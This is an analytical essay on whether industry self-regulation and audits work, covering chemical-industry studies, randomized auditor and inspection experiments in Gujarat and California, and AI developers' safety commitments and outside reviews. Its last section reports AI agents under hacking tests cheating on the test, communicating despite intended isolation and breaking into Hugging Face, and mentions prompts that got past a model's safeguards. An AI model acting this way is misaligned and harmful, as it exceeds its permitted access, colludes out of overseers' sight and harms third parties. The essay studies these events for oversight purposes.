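The published paper covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of that decline.

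The draft, which used 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee, found no significant average effect on pollution, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. It found a significant reduction in only about 1% of the yearly observations of members' plants. The estimated harm thus depends on the sample and the measure, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

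Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticise the data behind the earlier study by King and Lenox, who had used plants' reports of changes in production to estimate the plants' size in some years. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio of its new output to its old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

### Fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result for safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on their second 2013 paper. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which employers had to report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The data contained 304 such accidents in 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year).

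The instrument was the share of hazardous air pollutants in a firm's toxic releases. Federal law already required plants to install strict controls on these pollutants, so a firm with a high share would have had less extra work to do under Responsible Care's pollution code. The required equipment cleans exhaust air, so it presumably does not prevent falls or explosions.

As a check, they also used matching, which compares members' plants with outside plants that seemed equally likely to belong to the programme. Matching needs no instrument, but it corrects only for differences that researchers can measure. The estimates vary widely:

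| Method and period | Accidents per 100 plants a year, members compared with non-members |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison, 1988–2001 | 0.47 more |
| Matching, 1988–2001 | 0.66 fewer |
| Instrumental variable, 1988–2001 | 2.99 fewer (a 69.3% reduction) |
| Similar instrumental-variable model, 1995–2010 | No significant effect |

The model behind the 69.3% figure implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. Members' plants were larger and more polluting, but a difference that large is hard to accept without other evidence.

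Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also ran the model on a subset of 212 accidents that involved process failures, such as leaks and explosions, or breaches of safety standards related to the code. They estimated that members would have had 6.70 such accidents per 100 plants without the programme, more than the 4.31 they had estimated for accidents of every kind. A subset cannot contain more accidents than the whole, so at least one estimate must be badly off. The main result is also statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest threshold in common use, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant.

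The reason the instrument predicts membership is also uncertain. In the original study, firms with a high share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in an appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, found that such firms were less likely to be members in a later period. The same economists had predicted this in an earlier paper, reasoning that firms already paying for compulsory equipment would not want further costs. An instrument can either raise or lower membership, but it is less persuasive if researchers can explain both effects equally well.

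The matching estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents is easier to believe. That would still be a substantial benefit, a reduction of about 30% from what members' plants would otherwise have had.

### How one programme could do both

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that firms gain more financially from preventing accidents than from reducing pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Firms can often reduce accidents by getting senior managers to give safety more attention, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Responsible Care encouraged this attention through self-audits, reports signed by chief executives and regular meetings at which leading firms put pressure on the others. Cutting toxic releases, by contrast, often requires new equipment, and because the law did not restrict some of the chemicals, a firm might save nothing by emitting less of them.

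This explanation agrees with Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which firms need no legal duty to make the improvements that already pay.

That would explain why pollution failed to fall, but not why it rose. The cause may be moral hazard, with members relying on the programme's good reputation to protect them. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell good firms from bad when both belong. The programme's reputation would protect a firm less after a fatal accident, which is visible and brings an investigation.

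All these studies compare members and non-members that were subject to the same federal safety and environmental laws, so they estimate what a voluntary code adds to a statutory floor. They cannot show how well the code would work without that floor, and a firm's interest in preventing accidents may depend partly on legal liability and the risk of an OSHA fine.

### Certification by outsiders

Critics had long complained that nobody outside the industry checked whether members followed the code. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, recount that a campaign group telephoned 192 participating plants in 1992 to ask nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996. When the group repeated its test in 1998,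 only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the required information.

In 2002 the association decided to require independent certification, starting in 2005. Members had to obtain their first certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change among non-members, which removes fixed differences between the groups and any trend they share. Certification had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents, and adjusting for firms' choice to join did not change the result.

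However, accidents were so rare that the study could have missed a useful improvement. Even the larger sample in the 2014 version included only 150 accidents in 16 years, about 37% of them at members' facilities. The study observed certification for six years, and members' facilities had roughly 21 accidents in an average period of that length. A 30% reduction would have prevented about six of them, but such a count commonly rises or falls by four or five by chance.

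The 2014 paper also found no significant effect of membership on accidents between 1995 and 2010. Li and colleagues suggest that the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up. OSHA had also introduced a process-safety standard for dangerous chemicals in 1992, which applied to both members and non-members. By 2002, the association itself recognised that regulation had caught up with its code. If so, the later studies may have found little difference between members and non-members because the law now required much of what the code had once added.

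Certification may have done more to reduce pollution, on which the voluntary programme had performed badly. According to Li and colleagues, an early version of Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna's *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) gave some evidence that members cut their emissions more than other firms did after certification began.

### A better reputation

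Responsible Care was also meant to protect the industry's reputation, and it seems to have done so. Barnett and King examined 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 that each injured or killed someone. They measured how the share prices of other chemical firms moved over the following five days, relative to the movement expected from the wider market.

Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%. After Responsible Care began, it was negligible. Barnett and King found no significant effect of the time since the disaster, which counts against the explanation that investors had forgotten about Bhopal.

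The improvement came mainly because accidents at members' plants did less damage to other firms than before. Non-members benefited as much as members, so they could free-ride on the programme. Barnett and King attribute the change to openness. Members gave thousands of plant tours, told local officials in advance about the plants' hazards, and helped one another respond quickly when something went wrong. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears.

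Share prices reflect what investors expect customers, regulators and courts to do, and these expectations can improve while pollution does not. Investors may have been right to worry less if the programme made plants safer. But if firms adopted the code partly to make new laws less likely, as the forestalling model suggests, calmer investors would be a sign that the code was working for the firms, whether or not the public was safer.

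### Promises under inspection

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked when firms keep their promises. They studied industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an EPA policy, a firm that finds, reports and corrects its own violations can receive a reduced penalty or none. Some facilities that used the policy also committed to regular self-policing.

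Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had a poor compliance record or had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Voluntary commitments were therefore least reliable among the firms that most needed to improve. The result also suggests that frequent inspections may support managers who want to comply, while a direct threat may produce a promise that nobody inside the firm believes in.

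In a related study of the same EPA policy, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events, such as equipment failures, that released toxic pollution. Regulators also inspected these facilities less. Both effects were clear among facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of either among those with poor records.

The two studies' findings make it hard for regulators to decide how often to inspect facilities that police themselves well. Inspecting them less is reasonable, but heavy inspection is one of the conditions under which facilities keep their promises, so a regulator that cuts inspections too far may weaken the behaviour it is rewarding. Self-selection is also a problem, because a firm that reports its own violations may already be more conscientious than other firms.

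### A pledge followed by a mandate

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In March 2016, 20 carmakers, which together sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States, pledged to make it standard on nearly all their lighter passenger vehicles by the production year beginning in September 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, negotiated the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. NHTSA expected the pledge to make the technology standard three years sooner than a regulation would. Consumer advocates wanted a binding rule with penalties.

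All 20 carmakers kept the pledge. By the production year that ended in August 2023, each had fitted the system to at least 95% of the vehicles covered. Studies of real crashes suggest that such systems roughly halve how often a car runs into the one in front.

This promise was much easier to check than most in Responsible Care because it had a deadline and a numerical target, and the regulator and the institute published each company's progress every year. But it is uncertain how much the pledge itself achieved. The technology was already spreading, and safety ratings rewarded cars that had it. Nearly every carmaker signed, so there is also no good comparison group.

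The pledge required little of the systems. A car could qualify if it slowed by 10 miles per hour in a test at 12 or 25 miles per hour, and the system did not have to recognise pedestrians. In November 2021, Congress told NHTSA to set a binding minimum standard. The resulting rule, published in May 2024, requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

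As issued, the rule gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The carmakers' main trade association objected that available technology could not meet the standard in practice, and in January 2025 it asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule. As of late 2026, carmakers have no legal duty to meet the standard yet, so there are no crash figures under the rule to compare with the pledge's record. The rule is meant to greatly improve the basic systems that the pledge put into almost every new car.

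### Rare catastrophes

None of these estimates includes an accident like Bhopal. Barnett and King left Bhopal out of their calculations because it was so extreme, and the other chemical studies counted routine emissions or accidents that usually harmed a few workers.

As with offshore blowouts, a record with no catastrophes would be weak evidence that a programme prevents them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran observed members' plants for 7,929 plant-years. If plants outside the programme average one catastrophe every 10,000 plant-years, the chance of seeing none among members in that time is about 45% when the programme has no effect and 67% when it halves the risk.

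Researchers therefore have to use smaller accidents as a guide to larger ones, although the two can have different causes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel chaired by James Baker found that BP had treated its improving personal injury rate as evidence that its processes were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar mishaps, and are a poor guide to whether a tank is about to overflow. A code that makes managers more careful about such mishaps can reduce the number of accidents without making an explosion any less likely.

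## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

Regulators in India and California have used lotteries to decide which plants got an independent auditor or an inspection, which removes self-selection.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. The formal rules were strict. Auditors needed scientific degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for filing a false report.

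Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken. The board considered the reports too unreliable for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

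The economists worked with the board to test a new system on all 473 eligible plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
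| Who re-checks | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning |
| What a false report costs the auditor | Loss of the certificate, in theory | The same, plus lower pay in the second year |

In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

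Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, so the economists could compare auditors' reports with a second measurement in both groups. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit. In the re-checks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Auditors seem to have been inventing numbers that would satisfy the law without looking suspiciously good.

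The pattern was similar across the eight air and water pollutants. These approximate shares follow from the economists' estimates:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-check | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as compliant (the difference) | 29% | 5% |

The percentages refer to individual readings, not whole plants, because an auditor could report one pollutant truthfully and another falsely. The new system removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still understated some readings. They reported 39% of airborne particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

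Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. When the economists compared each firm only with itself, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system, where the client could not replace its auditor. The firms used the same people, with the same training and certificates, under both systems, so even if more honest auditors volunteered for the new one, that does not explain the result.

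### From honest reports to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the economists arranged a separate survey of pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. The average at those plants was 191 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30.

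Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping their readings at the 99th percentile lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believed the extreme readings were real, because these plants had violated the limits before.

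The share of readings within the legal limit was only about 3 percentage points higher under the new system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The board's use of penalties probably explains why the rise was so small. When its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Truthful audits therefore put mainly the worst polluters at risk of penalties, and those plants cleaned up. In the cost model that Braithwaite used, the reform raised the chance of detection, but a modest violation still cost too little to be worth correcting.

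The economists estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call these figures tentative. They followed the plants for only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might have begun to collude with auditors.

### Why the reforms came as a package

The experiment tested four changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each separately. The economists also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. A flat fee from a central fund does little if the plant can still choose the most lenient auditor. Re-checks are a weak deterrent while a reputation for leniency brings in business. Auditors assigned at random may skip the measurements if the fee does not cover them. Raising their pay without re-checks gives them more money for the same false report.

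This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. A government that can afford only one or two of the changes cannot tell from the results which to choose, or whether a partial reform would achieve anything.

Two comparisons suggest which parts of the package mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests the bonus helped, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after one of their plants was re-checked, which suggests that the prospect of another re-check mattered. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the result for the whole package.

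3ie, which helped fund the study, says in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the researchers promoted the findings within Indian government agencies and to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### Random safety inspections in California

Government inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt or has complained. Injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so simply comparing injuries before and after an inspection would overstate its effect. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, also inspected some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries.

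Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 that had not been inspected. They matched each inspected workplace to a control in the same industry and part of the state, with as close a number of employees as possible. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make injuries seem to rise.

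After a random inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% compared with the controls. The estimates are imprecise, and the true reductions could be as small as about 2% and 8%. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the improvement lasted at least five years.

The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or closed firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the controls. The estimated effect on employment ranged from a loss of 0.5% to a gain of 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The evidence on sales is weaker, since the data are consistent with a fall of up to 8.4%.

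Reviewers disagree about how close this study comes to a true experiment. Levine told Congress that its randomised design was the "gold standard", and *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) also calls the design randomised. But CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's service for reviewing research, classed it as nonexperimental in a review with the same title as the article. Cal/OSHA had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers had no list of the firms it had considered and passed over, so they selected the controls themselves. Inspectors could also skip some of the randomly chosen workplaces, and a few of these may have ended up among the controls.

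CLEAR's description seems more accurate. CLEAR still rated the causal evidence as moderate because the two groups had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections.

The study measures what an inspection adds when a statutory floor already exists. It leaves out firms that obeyed the rules without a visit, or because they feared one, so it does not measure the full effect of the law. It covers only single-site firms with at least ten employees.

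Levine was testifying about OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise employers with good safety systems. Members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but they must have below-average injury rates to join and stay. Levine asked Congress to imagine that 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and that the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those firms can join. Their injury rates will have fallen from average to below average after they adopted the methods, even though the methods did nothing.

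### More inspections in Gujarat

Alongside the audit experiment, the same four economists tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

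One reason was that the board already knew roughly which plants to inspect. When it chose for itself, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra random visits found fewer extreme violators, and the board reserved its severe penalties mostly for such violators. The economists modeled the board's choices and estimated that the inspections it targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental finding that doubling inspections achieved little.

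Random inspections seem to have worked better in California than in Gujarat, but the two studies measured different effects. The California study compared a visit with no visit. The Gujarat study added extra visits to an existing programme, and inspectors had visited nearly 80% of the plants in the audit experiment during the previous year.

Duflo and colleagues also concluded that the board had poor information about plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Accurate audits could provide some of that information, and inspectors could then visit the plants with the worst reports. Random checks are still useful because an auditor who could predict which readings the colleges would repeat would only need to be careful with those.

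### Designing an audit

Many proposals for better audits focus on auditors' qualifications, rotation and codes of conduct. Gujarat already required qualifications and rotation, yet auditors falsely reported compliance in nearly a third of readings. Accreditation can exclude people who do not know how to audit, but it does not remove a competent auditor's reason to please the client.

The safety audits of US offshore operators resemble Gujarat's old audit system, and the salaried steamboat inspectors of 1852 were closer to the new one. An industry can still pay for its own audits through a compulsory levy, as long as individual firms cannot withhold the money.

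One-year assignments may be impractical where an auditor needs months to understand the client, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such work. They also note that a few large audit firms with reputations to protect may have better incentives than many small ones, but that recent American history suggests reputation alone is not enough. Arthur Andersen, for example, was one of the world's largest audit firms when it approved Enron's accounts.

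A legislature can let firms audit themselves and still have outsiders repeat a random part of each audit, with a penalty if the results differ. The Gujarat experiment did not test this arrangement. The closest evidence is Short and Toffel's finding that American plants were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves where regulators inspected heavily, but that study did not assign inspections at random.

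### Risks without an agreed measure

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because two teams could measure the same chimney with the same method, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare the result with a legal limit. Some claims in a frontier developer's safety report can be checked in a similar way. An outside body could check whether the company ran the tests it describes, whether it ran them on the model it released, and whether it reported an incident by the deadline. Auditors who skipped these checks would be as easy to catch as those who skipped work at a textile factory, and the client's power to replace auditors would do as much damage.

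Other claims are judgements, for example that a model would give a would-be poisoner no meaningful help, or that a safeguard is good enough. A second team can repeat the developer's test and get the same score, but the score may be a poor guide to the danger. If the team gets a different score, it may have been better at drawing out what the model can do. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy is risky for these claims because accuracy can only be judged against another auditor's opinion. Auditors could earn the bonus by giving the conventional answer, even when they suspected it was wrong.

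Without a measure of harm, researchers also cannot test whether better checking reduces it, as these studies did for pollution or injuries. A further obstacle is that only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Even with 473 plants, the economists in Gujarat could not test their four reforms separately.

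## Checks of whether AI developers keep their voluntary commitments

Outsiders can check whether AI developers have kept some of their promises, even without an agreed measure of danger. The leading companies have made two main sets of joint promises, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Most have also written their own safety frameworks.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

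In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts, and to publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks, let outsiders report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. The remaining commitments were to study AI's risks to society and to use AI on problems such as disease. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues took effect.

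The promises made in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. The first sixteen companies to sign included the French company Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) and xAI, which had not signed in 2023. Each promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to set its own thresholds in the framework for when a model's risks would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

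### Scores based on public evidence

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, and each scored at least 60%.

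The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Companies that scored zero may still protect their weights, because the rubric gives credit only for precautions that outsiders can see, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret.

If companies are scored on published evidence, one that takes eight of ten promised steps but publishes evidence of only four scores 40%, the same as one that takes four and publishes evidence of them all. A company that describes all ten steps but takes none could score 100% until an insider exposes it. Public documents are good evidence of whether and when a company issued a report and what it later changed, but much weaker evidence of whether it ran its tests properly or acted on the results.

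Wang and colleagues also found that commitments were often worded too vaguely to tell what a company would have to do to keep them. They blame the scheme's design, under which companies made public promises but nobody was responsible for monitoring them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do but depends more on opinion. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in their own areas of expertise, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The average grades were C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, and D- for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

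The grades reflect how responsible the experts think each company is, not how many promises it has kept. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks by disagreeing with the institute. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, which it acknowledges is a significant limitation.

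Even so, the index suggests that some companies simply failed to publish a full safety framework. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the commitments in Seoul, but in July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the institute was still urging each to publish one.

### Late and missing reports

It is easier to check whether a safety report came out on time than whether it is any good. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 and published the first safety information about it three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that the release had been experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. The dates show that the public could use the model before it could read about the tests, but they do not show that the tests were late.

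xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months and took six. It released its Grok 4 model that July and the accompanying safety report about six weeks later. OpenAI published no system card at all for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, because it did not regard the model as a frontier one. The White House commitments covered only "significant" releases, so a company could omit a report and still claim to have kept its word.

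Much of this checking depends on a few people finding time for it. The Future of Life Institute credits Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran two websites that tracked developers' safety practices and claims. He last updated both in September 2025. A statutory inspectorate would normally have to appoint a successor.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

By mid-2026, five of the leading American and British developers had published frameworks and revised them. The institute's reviewers graded the frameworks separately from the companies' other work.

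| Company | Framework grade | What the institute credited | What it criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Detail, and commitments to outside audits | Thresholds in words instead of numbers; a weaker pledge to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ | Strong outside testing and broad risk assessment | Executives can override the company's Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | New coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use | No clear body that can stop a release without the executives |
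| Meta | C- | More detail on how it identifies risks | No mechanism for auditing the framework |
| xAI | D | — | No procedure that links a crossed threshold to a decision about release |

The criticisms of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI concern the same weakness. A threshold restrains a company only if crossing it has a consequence that the people who want to release the model cannot waive. The institute also recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Braithwaite proposed a similar duty for compliance directors who are overruled.

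### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when models advance faster than the company can follow its safety procedures.

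Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what the company will do alone. For its own part, Anthropic promises a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review. An appendix lists commitments relating to competitors. Anthropic had issued three further versions by 26 May.

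Anthropic's main argument, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, is that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that the world may become less safe if one pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* magazine it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

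Anthropic's argument depends on how much one developer's pause raises the risk from its rival. Suppose two developers are each about to train a model that carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 4%. If one pauses, its 2% disappears, but the other may become less careful because it now leads, or more dangerous customers and staff may move to it. The pause lowers the total risk if the rival's risk rises to 3%, but increases it if the rival's risk rises to 5%. Anthropic's argument therefore requires the rival's risk in this example to more than double, and nobody has measured how rivals respond to a pause.

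Anthropic already had several strong rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, but by 2026 its models were much closer to the dangerous levels, so keeping the pledge might soon have been expensive. A promise to pause that lapses when rivals are close behind offers little protection in a race and is unlikely to forestall a law.

Anthropic's new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, which one of its reviewers called a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

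In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly and published marked-up copies of most later revisions, so critics could see what it had removed. The new duties to report and seek outside review have also produced evidence the old pledge did not. The company's reason for the change supports the case for a statutory floor, because a law that made every domestic developer pause would remove at least the domestic part of the problem. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

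By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause. The institute points out that each endorsement was conditional on many companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. None had defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

### Who tests, who judges and who sees the evidence

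Anthropic's roadmap includes a small example of a self-audit. In February 2026, the company set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reports that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system's results with those from several months of bounties on its biological weapons safeguards.

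Anthropic wrote that goal, ran the comparison and decided it had succeeded. It left the original wording online, so readers can judge whether the result matches the promise. But they cannot repeat the comparison without the underlying findings, which Anthropic could hardly publish without helping people misuse its models.

Outside reviewers can partly check whether developers keep their commitments. In October 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. The report argued that the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging people's work in ways that led to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR still had to take many of the company's statements on trust, and its methods would not have caught deliberate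 deception.

METR's next review was less favourable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support that claim. METR (2026) also published an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, and it reached the same conclusion. METR found that the company's public case for its models' safety was incomplete, not that the models were dangerous. A statement written entirely in-house would probably not have revealed this.

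However, the review had no automatic consequence. Anthropic remains free to decide how much evidence is enough and where the thresholds lie. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A company may revise a threshold because researchers understand the danger better, or because a model is about to cross it. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies when the same company trains the model and sets the threshold. The report also includes a review of one of its risk assessments written by Claude, which is an even less independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

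METR has better incentives than the auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the plants they audited. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. But a reviewer that depends on access still risks losing it, because the company decides whether to grant it again.

Governments have also tested models by agreement. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes how American and British government institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. They found that certain prompts could get the model to give answers its safeguards should have blocked. The agreements let the institutes test the model but gave them no power to stop its release.

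### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that can carry out a task, for example by running programs, without a person approving each step. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents as trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

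OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, and they published their findings on 26 August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the three investigators had six days on site in total and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these details come from the investigators' own report.

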